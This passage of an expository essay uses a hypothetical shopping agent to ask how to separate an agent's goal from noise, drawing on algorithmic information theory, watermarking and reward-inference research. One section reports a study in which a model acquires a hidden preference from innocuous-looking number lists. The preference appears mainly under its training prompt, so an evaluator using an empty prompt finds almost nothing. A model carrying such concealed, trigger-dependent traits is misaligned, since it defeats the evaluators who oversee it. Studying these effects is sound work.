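The shopping agent's software might take the next number between 0 and 1 from such a generator before each choice, and buy the more expensive product if the number is below 0.1. Over a million choices, the noise model's code takes about 469,000 bits, while the program with the seed still takes about 3,300. Over 1,000 choices, the program is much longer than the 464-bit code, so the residual may have no deficiency. But if the observer already has the generator's code as side information, the program needs only the seed and some short instructions. If those instructions take 50 bits, the deficiency is about 158 bits even for the short record, though only someone who knows the seed could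 show it.

### Structure and randomness under a time limit

Finzi and colleagues divide the information in data into a part that a limited observer can learn and a part that stays unpredictable. They set a time allowance T and consider every program P that can, within T, calculate the probability of any given string and draw random samples from the same distribution. Each program provides a two-part code, which states a model first and then the data given the model. For a random source X, the average length of this code is

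|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)],

where |P| is the length of the program and E is the average over the strings that X might produce. Let P\* be the program that minimises this sum. Then

S_T(X) = |P\*| and H_T(X) = E[log₂ 1/P\*(X)].

S_T, the epiplexity, measures how much structure the observer can extract. H_T, the time-bounded entropy, is the number of bits that remain unpredictable even with the best model the observer can run within its time limit.

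If the shopping agent deviates independently with probability 0.1, the best model is a very short program that specifies the rate. Over a million choices, S_T is tiny and H_T is about 469,000 bits. If the agent deviates on every tenth choice, S_T is still tiny and H_T falls to about zero. A large S_T requires regularities that only a long program can describe, such as thousands of separate habits for different kinds of product.

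For a pseudorandom generator G with k-bit seeds and n-bit outputs, Finzi and colleagues prove that every polynomial time allowance gives

n − 2 − nε < H_T ≤ n + c and S_T ≤ c + nε,

where c is a constant and ε is the largest advantage that a fast program can have in telling the output from coin tosses. If ε were 10⁻¹² for the million-bit example, the time-bounded entropy would be within about two bits of a million, or above it by at most c. Ordinary Shannon entropy, which assumes unlimited computing power, is only 256 bits, because the seed determines everything.

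The proof extends the argument about the compressor. For coin tosses, the chance that a model saves at least t bits is at most 2⁻ᵗ. For the generator's output, the chance is at most 2⁻ᵗ + ε, since a larger difference would give a fast test that tells the output from coin tosses. Adding these chances for every t from 1 to n shows that the average saving is at most 1 + nε bits. A very short program that treats all strings as equally likely already achieves a total of n + c, so a longer model can do little to lower the average total.

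The theorem depends on drawing the seed at random after choosing the program. Once the seed is fixed, a short program can contain it and print the string quickly, so the string has a short description even under a complexity measure with a time limit. The limit T applies to running the program, not to finding it. This matters for noise claims because a behaviour record is a single string. An observer who can't compress the shopping agent's residual may lack the time to find a short program that would print it in a second.

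Applying a limit directly to single strings creates a different problem. Milovanov (2018), in *On Algorithmic Statistics for space-bounded algorithms*, measures a string by the shortest program that recognises it with limited memory, and looks for a simple set in which the string is typical. Every string has such a set under the memory limit, although some strings have none without it. If the shortest program that recognises the string has k bits, the string is typical of the set of all strings recognisable by programs of at most k bits, and that set has a very short definition. Finzi and colleagues find that a simple attempt to separate model from data under a time limit fails in a similar way, because an interpreter with a timer can serve as the model for every string. In either case, an observer could always produce a simple noise model that the residual appears to fit, so producing one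 would not be evidence that the deviations are noise.

### Why more time can't lengthen the description

The total S_T + H_T never rises when the observer gets more time. Every program that runs within the old time limit also runs within the new one, so the observer can keep the old description if there is no shorter one. For example, the shopping agent might deviate whenever the next digit of pi is an 8. An observer who gains enough time to calculate the digits can then replace the noise model's code with a short program.

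The two parts have no such guarantee individually. More time usually lets the observer learn more structure, so S_T grows and H_T shrinks. But sometimes S_T shrinks, because the observer now has time to run a simple program that replaces a complicated one.

Finzi and colleagues found a case of this in cellular automata, which are rows of cells, each 0 or 1, that all change at the same time. A cell's next value depends only on itself and its two neighbours, so a table of eight bits defines the whole rule. They trained neural networks to predict a row after 64 steps of rule 54. As the available computing power grew, networks that predicted the final row directly extracted more structure. Above a certain level, networks that worked through 16 intermediate stages gave a shorter total description, and the epiplexity dropped abruptly. The likely reason is that these networks had learned to apply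 the simple rule repeatedly, while the others had to learn how larger shapes move and collide.

An observer who finds a long, intricate explanation of an agent's deviations may lack the computing power to find a one-line explanation.

### Reading the split from a training curve

Nobody can search all programs, so Finzi and colleagues estimate the two quantities by training neural networks. Each network predicts the next symbol, or token, and its loss is the average number of bits needed to encode that token. The researchers record the loss on unseen data before each training step. The area between the curve of these losses and the final loss estimates the epiplexity. The final loss multiplied by the number of tokens in the data estimates the time-bounded entropy.

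If the loss falls steadily from 3 bits per token to 2 over a billion tokens, the area between the loss curve and the final loss is a triangle of 500 million bits, and the unpredictable part of a data set of the same size is 2 billion bits. The area is zero for random data because the loss never falls. It is also small for very simple data, because the loss drops at once and then stays flat, but in that case the final loss is small as well.

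The computing budget includes training. A network with N parameters takes about 6ND arithmetic operations to train on D tokens and another 2N for each token of data it then encodes. For a given budget, the researchers vary N, D and other settings and choose the combination that gives the shortest total description.

Finzi and colleagues concede that the area is not a rigorous estimate, since it is the difference between two numbers that may both be too high. They also use a stricter method, in which one network learns from samples produced by another. It takes two to ten times as long and usually gives a much smaller epiplexity, by a factor of several. The two methods mostly rank similar data sets in the same order, so the area is more useful for comparing data sets than for counting bits.

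One experiment trained networks on 100 million tokens to take a row of 64 cells and predict the row after 48 applications of an 8-bit rule. The networks quickly learned rule 15, which produces repeating patterns. Rule 54 gave a mixture of structure and unpredictability. The networks made no progress on rule 30, whose output had almost maximal time-bounded entropy and no measurable epiplexity, even though a short program that applied the rule 48 times would have predicted every cell.

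In an easier version, the researchers used rows of 32 cells and only four steps of rule 30, and hid up to five of the starting cells. With h cells hidden, there are 2ʰ possible starting rows, and the best possible loss is h bits for the whole final row. The networks reached this minimum, but the computing power they needed grew exponentially with h. Someone who stopped training earlier would have counted some of the learnable structure as noise.

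For tests on natural data, the researchers used networks of up to 160 million parameters and a budget of 6 × 10¹⁸ operations. In 5 billion tokens of small greyscale images, more than 99 per cent of the information was random to these networks, mostly because they couldn't predict the exact brightness of each pixel. Web text contained the most structure, followed by records of chess games and then the images.

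These percentages depend on which networks were used and how much computing power they had. As with a file compressor, a network's good predictions show that the data has structure, but a flat loss curve shows only that this network didn't find any. The network failed on rule 30, for example, even though we know the rule that generated the data.

### The seed behind sampled text

The software that samples a language model's words usually takes its random numbers from a pseudorandom generator. JAX, a widely used library, generates them by encrypting the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, with the seed as the key. The weights, prompt and seed therefore determine the text if the hardware repeats the arithmetic exactly.

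Suppose the shopping agent is a language model that gives the more expensive product a probability of 0.1 in every pair. Someone with the weights, the prompts and the random seed can rerun the software and predict all 100 deviations, so for them the sampling noise has a pattern. To everyone else, the deviations look like independent chance events. If the instructions for rerunning the software and predicting the deviations take 50 bits, the residual's deficiency given this side information is about 414 bits. The seed existed before the agent made any choices, so it also meets the condition that side information must not come from the residual.

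If the agent receives the same 1,000 pairs again and the software starts from the same seed, the agent will deviate on the same 100 pairs even if nothing about those pairs affected it. An observer who doesn't know about the seed might conclude that something about the products caused the deviations. The second run needs a new seed so that only influences other than the random draw carry over from the first.

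Knowing the seed also doesn't reveal the agent's goal. It explains why the agent deviated on choice 17 but not choice 18, but a different seed would produce different deviations. A regularity in the probabilities, such as a preference for certain suppliers, would remain. An observer who calls the deviations sampling noise should therefore mean that the model's probabilities contain no further pattern.

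The seed explains the residual, but recovering the seed from the residual is much harder. With unlimited computing power, the information that two strings share is symmetric up to a constant. Finzi and colleagues prove that this symmetry fails for observers with limited computing power if one-way permutations exist. A one-way permutation is a one-way function that shuffles all the strings of a given length n. When such a function turns X into Y, describing Y first and then X takes more bits than describing X first and then Y, and the difference eventually exceeds any fixed multiple of log n as n grows. In a test with eight steps of rule 30, a network reached the theoretical minimum loss when predicting the later row from the earlier one, but stayed above the minimum in the opposite direction.

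### Patterns that only a key reveals

A company can use the random draw to mark text as its own. *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models* (Christ, Gunn and Zamir, 2023) describes a mark that nobody can detect without a secret key. It uses a pseudorandom function, which takes a key and an input and returns a value that looks random to anyone without the key. Such functions also exist exactly when one-way functions do.

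The scheme treats text as a string of bits. For the j-th bit, the model supplies the probability pⱼ that the bit is 1, and the key supplies a number uⱼ between 0 and 1. The software writes a 1 if uⱼ is at most pⱼ, and a 0 otherwise. Since uⱼ looks uniformly random to anyone without the key, the j-th bit appears to be 1 with probability pⱼ, as usual.

Someone with the key can calculate a score for each bit:

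- ln(1/uⱼ) if the bit is 1
- ln(1/(1 − uⱼ)) if the bit is 0.

Text written without the key scores an average of 1 per bit. Watermarked text scores an average of 1 + ln 2 × H(pⱼ), where H(pⱼ) is the entropy of that bit. The extra term arises because the software tends to write a 1 when uⱼ is small and a 0 when uⱼ is large. The detector doesn't need the prompt or the model's probabilities.

We can apply the same score to the shopping agent. Let 1 stand for a deviation, with probability 0.1 on every choice, and let the key supply the random numbers. The entropy is 0.469 bits per choice, so the average score is about 1.325. Over 1,000 choices, the total should be about 1,325, compared with 1,000 for a record unrelated to the key. The standard deviation for an unrelated record is about 32, so the difference is about ten standard deviations. A key holder would be practically certain that the residual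 has a pattern, even though everyone else finds none.

This simple version is safe for only one text, because reusing the same numbers would make separate texts resemble each other. Christ and colleagues solve this by starting each text with genuinely random choices. Once those choices contain enough randomness, the software combines them with the key to produce new numbers for the rest of the text. The detector tries each possible beginning in turn.

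"Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models" proves that, if one-way functions exist, no polynomial-time program without the secret key can tell the watermarked model from the original, even if it can send both any prompts it likes and choose each prompt after seeing the earlier answers. It also proves that text written independently of the key has a negligible chance of triggering the watermark detector.

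Detection requires enough randomness in the text. If the model has only one possible answer to a prompt, any mark would noticeably change that answer. For a text of L bits and a key of λ bits, the randomness required for the guarantee grows in proportion to λ√L. With a 128-bit key and a proportionality constant of 1, this is about 4,000 bits for 1,000 choices, far more than the 469 in the agent's record. For a million choices it is 128,000 bits, and the record contains about 469,000. The proven guarantee therefore probably covers only the longer record, although the score can reveal a pattern before the guarantee applies.

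Watermarks show that every outside evaluator may truthfully say "no test we can run finds a pattern" and still have no reason to think there is no pattern. More tests wouldn't help unless one of them broke the cryptography. To rule out a keyed pattern, an evaluator must either have access to the software that makes the draw or replace that software's random numbers with their own.

### What different learners extract from the same numbers

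Observers differ in more than computing time. Finzi and colleagues note that their definitions also work if we replace the time limit with another restriction, such as the set of models a given network can reach by a given training method. This describes real learners better, since a learner's training method may lead it away from a pattern even when it has plenty of time.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, give an example of data that look like noise to a human reader. They told one language model, the teacher, that it loved a certain animal, and had it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They kept 10,000 answers that contained only correctly formatted numbers, and trained a second model, the student, on them without showing it the instruction about the animal. They then gave the student 50 different prompts, asking questions such as what its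 favourite animal was, and collected 100 answers to each.

The students were copies of the same model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, but the researchers varied how training could change them. In low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, training leaves each original weight matrix W₀ alone and adds a correction to it:

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA,

where α sets the size of the correction and r is its rank. B has r columns and A has r rows, so a low rank allows the matrix to change in only a few independent directions. Full fine-tuning lets training change all the weights freely.

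Before training, 8.9 per cent of the model's answers mentioned a wolf. The table gives the percentages after training on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher. The researchers trained all the students with the model's default system prompt, a standing instruction that identifies it as Qwen, then questioned them with either that prompt or an empty one.

| Rank | Same prompt | Empty prompt |
|---|---|---|
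| 2 | 1.0 | 11.4 |
| 4 | 9.1 | 12.0 |
| 8 | 20.8 | 12.9 |
| 16 | 22.0 | 13.1 |
| 32 | 50.4 | 12.9 |
| 64 | 46.3 | 12.8 |
| 128 | 37.1 | 10.8 |
| 256 | 22.0 | 10.7 |

With the same prompt, the preference rises to 50.4 per cent at rank 32 and then declines. Under full fine-tuning, the effect disappears. With an empty prompt, the preference is 12.9 per cent at rank 32 and stays between 10 and 14 per cent at every rank, so this is probably how often the model mentions wolves without a system prompt.

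The exact position of the peak is uncertain. When Nief and colleagues averaged over six experiments, the wolf preference was strongest at rank 64, while a preference for cats was strongest at rank 8. The results depended much more on the random seed used to generate the numbers than on the seed used in training, so the chance selection of numbers, which could look like sampling noise, affected how much of the preference the student acquired. The scoring was also crude. It counted only the exact name of the animal, so it missed "wolverine", which students of a wolf-loving teacher often gave as their favourite.

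The decline at high ranks is consistent with the rule that a more powerful observer never needs a longer description. A rank-256 correction can represent everything that a rank-32 correction can, but the rule applies to the best available model, and training finds only one of many models that fit the numbers. Nief and colleagues suggest that some students learn the distribution of the digits directly, while others reproduce it through the teacher's preference. They measured the preference, not how well each student compressed the numbers, so a student that showed no preference for wolves may have predicted the numbers just as well.

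Their title calls the effect an artifact of LoRA, and it disappeared under full fine-tuning, which supports this for the models they tested. That doesn't show the number lists were noise, because the student had no other contact with the teacher, and any preference it acquired from the teacher must have come through the numbers. The training method determined whether the student acquired it.

The prompt's effect matters just as much to anyone who tests a model for unwanted habits. Switching off the correction only at the word "Qwen" in the default prompt removed most of the effect, and switching it on only there restored most of it. An evaluator who questioned the rank-32 student with an empty prompt would have found almost nothing unusual, even though the student mentioned wolves in half its answers under the prompt it was trained with.

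## Where the goal ends and the noise begins

An observer who finds a pattern in a residual can change the attributed goal to include it. If the shopping agent's 100 deviations favour certain brands, the observer can add a preference for those brands to the goal, and the residual shrinks. An observer who keeps doing this will eventually have no deviations left, but the goal will be just a copy of the record. To know when to stop, the observer needs a way to penalize additions to the goal.

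### Two-part codes

The length of a two-part code includes the length of the model. *Kolmogorov's Last Discovery?* (Semenov, Shen and Vereshchagin, 2023) illustrates this with a biased coin that lands heads about two times in three. To describe 1,000 tosses, we can state the number of heads, which takes about 10 bits, and then the sequence's position in the list of all sequences with that many heads, which takes about 913 bits.

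A goal attribution can serve as the model. Let A be the set of all records that depart from the attribution's predictions in exactly 100 places, and let #A be the number of records in A. The description of a record x in A then has length

K(A) + log₂ #A.

The prices and other facts about the products count as side information, so the description doesn't have to include them. Suppose it takes 50 bits to state that the agent buys the cheaper product and deviates 100 times. Specifying which choices were deviations takes another 464 bits, for a total of 514, compared with 1,000 for listing every choice directly.

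The optimality deficiency of a model is the number of bits this description wastes compared with the shortest program for x:

δ(x, A) = K(A) + log₂ #A − K(x).

The optimality deficiency differs from the randomness deficiency because it also counts the bits needed to describe the model. Suppose someone adds a clause to the attribution that rules out one particular record, picked at random from the 6.4 × 10¹³⁹ that the attribution allows. Stating the clause takes about 464 bits. The randomness deficiency hardly changes, because the set has lost only one member, but the optimality deficiency rises by about 464 bits. A residual can therefore look like perfect noise even when the attributed goal is full of useless detail.

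Vereshchagin and Shen prove that such detail can always be removed. If a model's optimality deficiency exceeds its randomness deficiency by k bits, another model is about k bits simpler and fits the data as well.

Nobody can compute either deficiency, because both depend on Kolmogorov complexity. But K(x) is the same for every attribution of the same record, so two observers can compare attributions by their total lengths. Vereshchagin and Shen imagine scientists competing to explain some data. Although none of them can prove that their model leaves nothing unexplained, they can compare models by adding each model's length to the length of what it leaves unexplained.

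### Kolmogorov's structure function

In talks in 1973 and 1974, Kolmogorov asked how much a model leaves over when its complexity is limited. His structure function is

h_x(α) = min {log₂ #A : x ∈ A, K(A) ≤ α}.

An observer whose model is limited to α bits still needs at least h_x(α) more bits to pick out the record x. Apart from small logarithmic terms, h_x(α) can't fall below K(x) − α, because the model and those extra bits together describe x.

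We can make any model more specific by cutting the list of records it allows into 2ˢ equal blocks and naming the block that contains x. The model grows by s bits and the remainder shrinks by s, so the total length stays the same. So once the graph of h_x reaches the line K(x) − α, it follows that line down to zero. The simplest model on the line contains all the structure in the record, and a more complex one also includes some of the noise.

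Suppose the shopping agent's record has no description shorter than 514 bits, and no model simpler than the 50-bit goal predicts it better than chance. The graph then stays near 1,000 until α reaches 50, drops to 464, and falls by one bit for each further bit of α until it reaches zero at 514. The goal ends at the drop, because the first 50 bits of the model remove 536 bits from the remainder and each later bit removes only one.

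Vereshchagin and Vitányi, in *Kolmogorov's Structure Functions and Model Selection*, prove that minimising the length of the two-part code selects a best-fitting model among those of limited complexity, up to logarithmic terms. This holds for each individual record, even if the true source is not among the models. To show why fit matters more than the true source, they give the example of a fair coin that happens to produce 100,000 zeros. A method that answers "fair coin" would be a bad one, even though it names the right source.

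According to Vereshchagin and Shen, no algorithm can approximately locate the drop for every string, even when it is also given the string's complexity. An observer can keep finding shorter descriptions but may never know whether the current division between goal and noise is final.

### A tie at 514 bits

Suppose a second observer proposes that the agent buys the cheaper product unless one of a long list of brand preferences overrides the price. This goal takes 450 bits to state and leaves only eight deviations. There are about 2.4 × 10¹⁹ ways to place eight deviations among 1,000 choices, so identifying the actual record among them takes about 64 bits. The total is again 514 bits.

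| Attribution | Model (bits) | Remainder (bits) | Total (bits) | Deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper product | 50 | 464 | 514 | 100 |
| Cheaper product, with brand preferences | 450 | 64 | 514 | 8 |
| List of all choices | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 0 |

At least 92 choices are noise if the agent only wants to save money but deliberate if it has brand preferences. The reverse may be true of some of the eight remaining deviations, since they could be purchases of the cheaper product.

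The list of all choices treats nothing as noise, and it is 486 bits longer than the description that uses the goal. The shortest program that prints the record also treats nothing as noise, but it is at most about 514 bits long, so it does at least as well as the goal description. Semenov and colleagues point out that every string has such a model and that its total length is always the smallest possible. They consider it too specific because it includes the accidents of the data, and they recommend choosing the simplest model among those with the shortest total. Total length alone therefore never shows that any of an agent's choices are noise.

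This rule favours the 50-bit goal for good reason. Whatever the agent did, cutting the list of 6.4 × 10¹³⁹ records into 2⁴⁰⁰ blocks turns the 50-bit model into a 450-bit model with a 64-bit remainder. In general, we can't reverse this step to turn a complex model into a simple one with the same total number of bits.

A block of a list hardly counts as a goal, but a similar method produces rules that make definite predictions. Vereshchagin and Shen consider models for a message sent through a noisy channel, where each model contains a central string and every string within a certain number of changes of it. They note that smaller sets of this kind can cover a larger one with little waste. For a goal attribution, the central string is the list of predictions and the changes are the deviations. In the example, a counting argument shows that about 2⁴¹⁰ lists of predictions are enough to put every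 record with 100 deviations within eight deviations of at least one list. Naming the right list therefore takes about 410 bits, and the total is about 523 bits, plus a program that generates the lists.

So for any such record, some rule of roughly 460 bits cuts the deviations from 100 to eight, even if the agent deviated at random. The brand preferences might still be real, but their fit to these 1,000 choices is little evidence for them.

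Another 1,000 choices would break the tie. If the agent really has the brand preferences and deviates from them eight more times, describing all 2,000 choices takes about 581 bits with the longer goal and 983 with the goal of buying cheaply, which leaves 200 deviations. If the preferences only fitted accidents in the first 1,000 choices, the longer goal might leave 100 deviations among the new ones. The description would then take about 1,052 bits, 69 more than with the simple goal.

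### Strings that no simple model fits

The structure function may have no early drop. Kolmogorov called a string (α, β)-stochastic if some model of complexity at most α contains it with randomness deficiency at most β. A string is non-stochastic if it meets this condition only when α or β is large, so no simple model fits it well.

Vereshchagin and Shen prove that whenever α + β is less than n by more than a fixed multiple of log n, some n-bit string is not (α, β)-stochastic. The idea of the proof is to list all the sets that are both simple and small enough, and take the first string that none of them contains.

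In the most extreme cases, the graph falls by only one bit for each bit added to the model until α reaches K(x), and then drops to zero. The only models for such a string are the set of all strings of its length, arbitrary pieces of that set, and the string itself, so an observer can't divide it into a simple goal and noise. A program can also restore the whole string from any K(x) of its bits with only a little extra information.

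Vereshchagin and Shen say that whether real data are ever like this is partly a philosophical question, but their theorems show that it is unlikely for data from simple sources. A short program with access to random bits has only a tiny chance of producing a highly non-stochastic string. This is because such strings contain a lot of information about which programs halt, and a random process is very unlikely to produce much information about any fixed string, an argument they trace to Levin.

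This is less reassuring for a language model, which may have billions of weights, because the bound on a model's complexity includes the length of the program that produced the data. Every 1,000-bit string has a model of about 1,000 bits, namely the string itself, so the theorem is uninformative about a record of 1,000 choices. The theorem becomes useful again if the observer has the weights as side information.

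### Two observers who may both be right

Dennett discussed disagreements like the one about brand preferences in *Real Patterns* (1991). Suñé and Martínez, in *Real patterns and indispensability*, report his view that data contain a pattern exactly when some description of them is shorter than a bit-by-bit copy. Two observers can therefore find different patterns in the same data and count different parts as noise. Dennett held that both can be right to use the pattern they see, because one may prefer a simple pattern with many errors and the other a complicated one with few. He argued that the same holds for beliefs: two ways of attributing them could give different predictions, with no deeper fact to settle which attribution is right.

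Suppose both observers of the shopping agent bet one unit at even odds on each choice. The one who expects the cheaper product wins 900 bets and loses 100, for a profit of 800 units. The one who also uses the brand preferences makes 984. Which goal is more useful depends on who is using it and why. The agent's owner may only want a rough forecast of the bills, while a manufacturer whose brand the agent avoids needs the longer goal.

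Dennett is persuasive about how people use patterns. For the choices recorded so far, the two attributions have the same total length, and each is useful to somebody. But a 450-bit goal that left 100 deviations would be no more accurate than the 50-bit one and much harder to use. The two observers also make different predictions, so further choices could give one of them a clear advantage. Dennett declined to say whether his view was "a sort of instrumentalism or a sort of realism".

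### Whether empirical data compress

McAllister (2009) goes further than Dennett. In *What do patterns in empirical data tell us*, he argues that every data set exhibits all possible patterns, each with its own noise term, and that the size of the noise term has no bearing on whether a pattern is evidence of a structure in the world. This develops his 1997 argument that investigators stipulate which pattern counts.

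His claim about noise terms is true of the shopping agent. We can compare its record with any of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible lists of predictions, and each comparison leaves some residual. But most of those lists take about 1,000 bits to state, and their residuals take nearly 1,000 more.

Very few records fit a short rule with a small residual. There are at most 2⁵⁰ self-delimiting programs of up to 50 bits, and each predicts, with 100 or fewer deviations, about 2⁴⁶⁵ of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible records. If the agent had chosen by tossing a fair coin, the chance that any of these programs would predict its record that closely would be less than one in 10¹⁴⁵. Whether a pattern is evidence of anything therefore depends heavily on the amount of noise.

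In 2003 McAllister made a different claim, that raw empirical data are incompressible. Wheeler (2019), in *Compressibility and the Algorithmic Theory of Laws*, separates four arguments for it:

- Past scientific laws have not reproduced the data exactly. Balmer's formula for the wavelengths of light from hydrogen, for example, matched his measurements only to within one part in 40,000.
- Raw data pass statistical tests of randomness.
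- If data were compressible, scientists would learn nothing by collecting more.
- Each measurement reflects its own mixture of disturbances, such as friction, dirt and vibration, so no single rule can compress them all.

Wheeler rejects all four arguments. The test that raw data pass most convincingly compares them with a random walk, but the digits of pi also pass it, even though a short program can print them. New data can also be informative even if they are compressible, because a scientist may not have found the best rule. Wheeler replies to the fourth argument that a simple rule for a whole system can produce local data that look irregular. This is possible, but it does little to help a scientist who has only the local data.

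Twardy, Gardner and Dowe replied to McAllister in 2005 that data do compress under minimum message length, a form of two-part code that Chris Wallace and David Boulton introduced in 1968. A message in this code contains a law and then the distance of each measurement from the law's prediction, so the law doesn't have to be exact. If Balmer's formula predicts a wavelength to one part in 40,000, it saves about 15 bits on each measurement, and after a moderate number of measurements the total saving exceeds the bits needed to state the formula. As Wheeler reports, Twardy and colleagues pointed to dozens and perhaps hundreds of papers that apply the method to data from fields such as psychiatry, protein structure and wildfire prediction. Suñé and Martínez add that photographs and sound recordings can be empirical data, and ordinary software compresses them without loss.

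McAllister (2005) answered these critics in *Algorithmic Compression of Empirical Data*. According to Wheeler, he objected that the method must still record a distance for every data point, so an infinite data set produces an infinite message and nothing becomes shorter. His objection doesn't affect behaviour records, because they are finite. Even in an endless record, the shopping agent's choices would take about 0.47 bits each instead of one bit.

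Twardy and colleagues also argue that the theory that compresses the data best is the most probable one. In a two-part code, stating a theory with prior probability P(T) takes −log₂ P(T) bits, and stating data with probability P(D|T) under that theory takes −log₂ P(D|T) bits. The total is −log₂ [P(T) × P(D|T)], which is smallest when the product in brackets is largest. By Bayes' theorem, that product is the theory's probability given the data, multiplied by P(D), which is the same for every theory.

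For the shopping agent, this makes the two 514-bit attributions equally probable, but only because the code gives the simple goal a prior probability of 2⁻⁵⁰ and the longer goal one of 2⁻⁴⁵⁰. An observer with good reason to expect brand preferences could use a code that states them in 300 bits and would then prefer the longer goal by 150 bits.

Compression can also miss a true law. Chibbaro and Vulpiani (2017), in *Compressibility, Laws of Nature, Initial Conditions and Complexity*, consider a number between 0 and 1 that changes by the rule

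xₜ₊₁ = 2xₜ mod 1.

In binary, each step deletes the first digit after the point and moves the others one place to the left. If we write down the first digit at every step, 1,000 steps give us the first 1,000 digits of the starting number. For almost every starting number, those digits are incompressible. The rule is deterministic, but knowing it barely shortens a description of the digits. Chibbaro and Vulpiani conclude that laws of nature are more than compressed data.

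A single compressible data set refutes McAllister's general claim that data are incompressible. But he is right that most of the information in a data set can lie outside its laws, since 464 of the 514 bits in the agent's shortest known description may be incompressible. The claim of Twardy and colleagues still works as a way to compare theories if the observer can defend the prior probabilities, but it doesn't guarantee that the winning theory describes the process that produced the data.

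### Indispensable patterns

Suñé and Martínez think that we couldn't tell which patterns are real even from a perfect two-part code. Such a code describes a whole data set at once, whereas scientists usually study partial regularities. Biologists, for example, study stretches of DNA called CpG islands, which are unusually rich in one combination of letters. They can learn something important about a genome from where these islands are, but they can't reconstruct the genome from that alone.

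A useful pattern may also contain noise. In parts of the DNA of the worm *C. elegans*, clusters of the letters A and T recur about every ten positions. The letters and their spacing may be partly accidental, and a two-part code would encode those accidents as noise. But they are still part of the pattern that matters to the worm's genetics.

Suñé and Martínez therefore ask whether a pattern is redundant. A pattern Q that carries information about data D is dispensable if there is another pattern P such that

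K(D|P, Q) = K(D|P) and K(P) < K(Q).

In other words, P is simpler than Q and already contains everything that Q reveals about the data. A pattern is real if it is indispensable for at least one data set. This criterion was designed to exclude padded patterns, such as a genuine regularity with a long random string attached, which an earlier definition by James Ladyman and Don Ross counted as real.

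Neither of the shopping agent's two goals makes the other unnecessary. The 50-bit goal is simpler, but the longer one, which adds the brand preferences, includes everything the simpler one shows and reduces what is left to describe from 464 bits to 64. As far as this comparison goes, both patterns are real, which supports Dennett's view of the two observers.

But the criterion also counts some noise as a real pattern. Suppose the positions of the agent's first 20 deviations form an incompressible string. That string carries information about the record, and no simpler string contains all of that information, so it counts as a real pattern. The criterion is therefore good at removing redundancy but can't show where a goal ends. Suñé and Martínez notice a related problem, which is that anyone can make a random string count as a real pattern by inventing a data set that repeats it. They respond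 that the data must come from actual research, but that requirement doesn't exclude the 20 deviations.

### Planners and rewards

The 50-bit goal combines what the agent wants with a rule for getting it. Armstrong and Mindermann treat the want and the rule separately in a study of whether a machine could learn what people want by watching them. They discuss humans, but the mathematics applies to any agent.

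They assume that the observer already knows a person's policy π, which gives the person's action in every possible situation. Watching the person would therefore teach the observer nothing more. A reward function R assigns a number between −1 and 1 to each action a in each situation s. A planner p turns a reward function into a policy, and it includes all the person's skills, biases and mistakes. A planner and a reward function are compatible with the policy if p(R) = π.

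Every reward function is compatible with every policy, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward and produces π anyway. Armstrong and Mindermann construct three pairs that fit any policy perfectly:

- **Greedy.** The reward R_π is 1 for the action that the person takes in each situation and 0 for every other action. The planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
- **Anti-greedy.** The reward is −R_π, which is −1 for the action that the person takes and 0 for every other action. The planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.
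- **Indifferent.** The reward is 0 for everything. The planner produces π whatever the reward function is.

Under the greedy pair, the shopping agent wanted to make each of its 1,000 choices, including the 100 more expensive ones. Under the anti-greedy pair, it always picked what it disliked most. Under the indifferent pair, it had no preferences and followed a fixed routine. All three pairs fully explain the 1,000 choices, so none of them requires any noise.

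### Why simplicity does not exclude these pairs

A preference for simpler explanations gives little reason to reject these three pairs, even if they seem contrived, because each is at most a few instructions longer than the simplest compatible pair. Applying any compatible pair's planner to its reward gives the policy, and a few more instructions turn the policy into any of the three.

Suppose the shortest program that reproduces the agent's 1,000 choices takes 514 bits. The greedy pair adds instructions to reward whatever this program chooses and to take the most rewarded action. If those instructions take 30 bits, the greedy pair takes 544. Any other pair that reproduces all the choices must take nearly 514 bits, because running it is also a way to reproduce them. Another pair can therefore be at most slightly more than 30 bits shorter than the greedy pair.

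Simplicity also can't distinguish a reward from its opposite. For any planner p, let −p be the planner that reverses the reward before using it, so that (−p)(R) = p(−R). Then

(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π.

The reversed pair gives exactly the same behaviour and needs only two extra minus signs. Armstrong and Mindermann give an example where both readings are believable. Alice has a strong hand at poker and calls Bob's bet. She may want to win his money and think her cards are better, or she may want to flatter him by losing and judge from his confidence that his cards are better. The two reward functions are exact opposites in this situation, and both explain her call.

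Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't help much. Penalizing running time still leaves the indifferent pair simple, because its planner just carries out the policy. Limiting the reward's complexity alone allows the indifferent pair, whose reward is trivial, and limiting the planner's complexity alone allows the greedy pair. Even a requirement that the planner and the reward be about equally complex can be met by using the greedy pair in some situations and the indifferent pair in the rest.

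These results depend on the description language, even with the invariance theorem. In a rigged language, the sensible pair could be the program 0 and all the others could be extremely long. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore call a language reasonable if the operations that produce the three pairs and the reversal add at most c bits to any pair, for some c that seems "intuitively low enough". This standard is imprecise, but ordinary programming languages probably meet it. For example, finding the action with the highest reward needs only a short loop.

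They also conjecture, with arguments but no proof, that the sensible explanation of a person's behaviour is more complex than these three. A sensible planner would have to specify the size of every bias. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much people would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. People from different cultures also disagree about what is rational, so choosing one account requires information that the policy doesn't contain. The conjecture is plausible for humans but less clearly so for a shopping agent, whose sensible explanation may be quite short.

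If we allow a residual, we can use simplicity to choose between explanations. The greedy pair for the full record includes all 100 deviations in the reward. If we choose the simplest model among those with the shortest total, we reject this pair in favour of the 50-bit goal, which leaves the deviations as noise. But we can build the same pairs for the policy of always buying the cheaper product. The agent may want to save money and be good at it, or want to spend as much as possible and be consistently bad at it. Both explanations take about 50 bits and leave the same 100 deviations, though under the second, those are the only times the agent got what it wanted. Compression can therefore separate the regular choices from the irregular ones, but it can't show that the regularity is a goal.

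### What observers have to assume

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs normative assumptions, which are assumptions about the reward or the planner that nobody can derive from behaviour alone. People often agree about what someone else wants and when that person is being irrational, so they must already share such assumptions. The usual assumption in inverse reinforcement learning, that people choose rationally apart from random errors, is too strong because it leaves out systematic biases, while an assumption of simplicity is too weak. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few modest assumptions between these extremes will be enough when combined with data.

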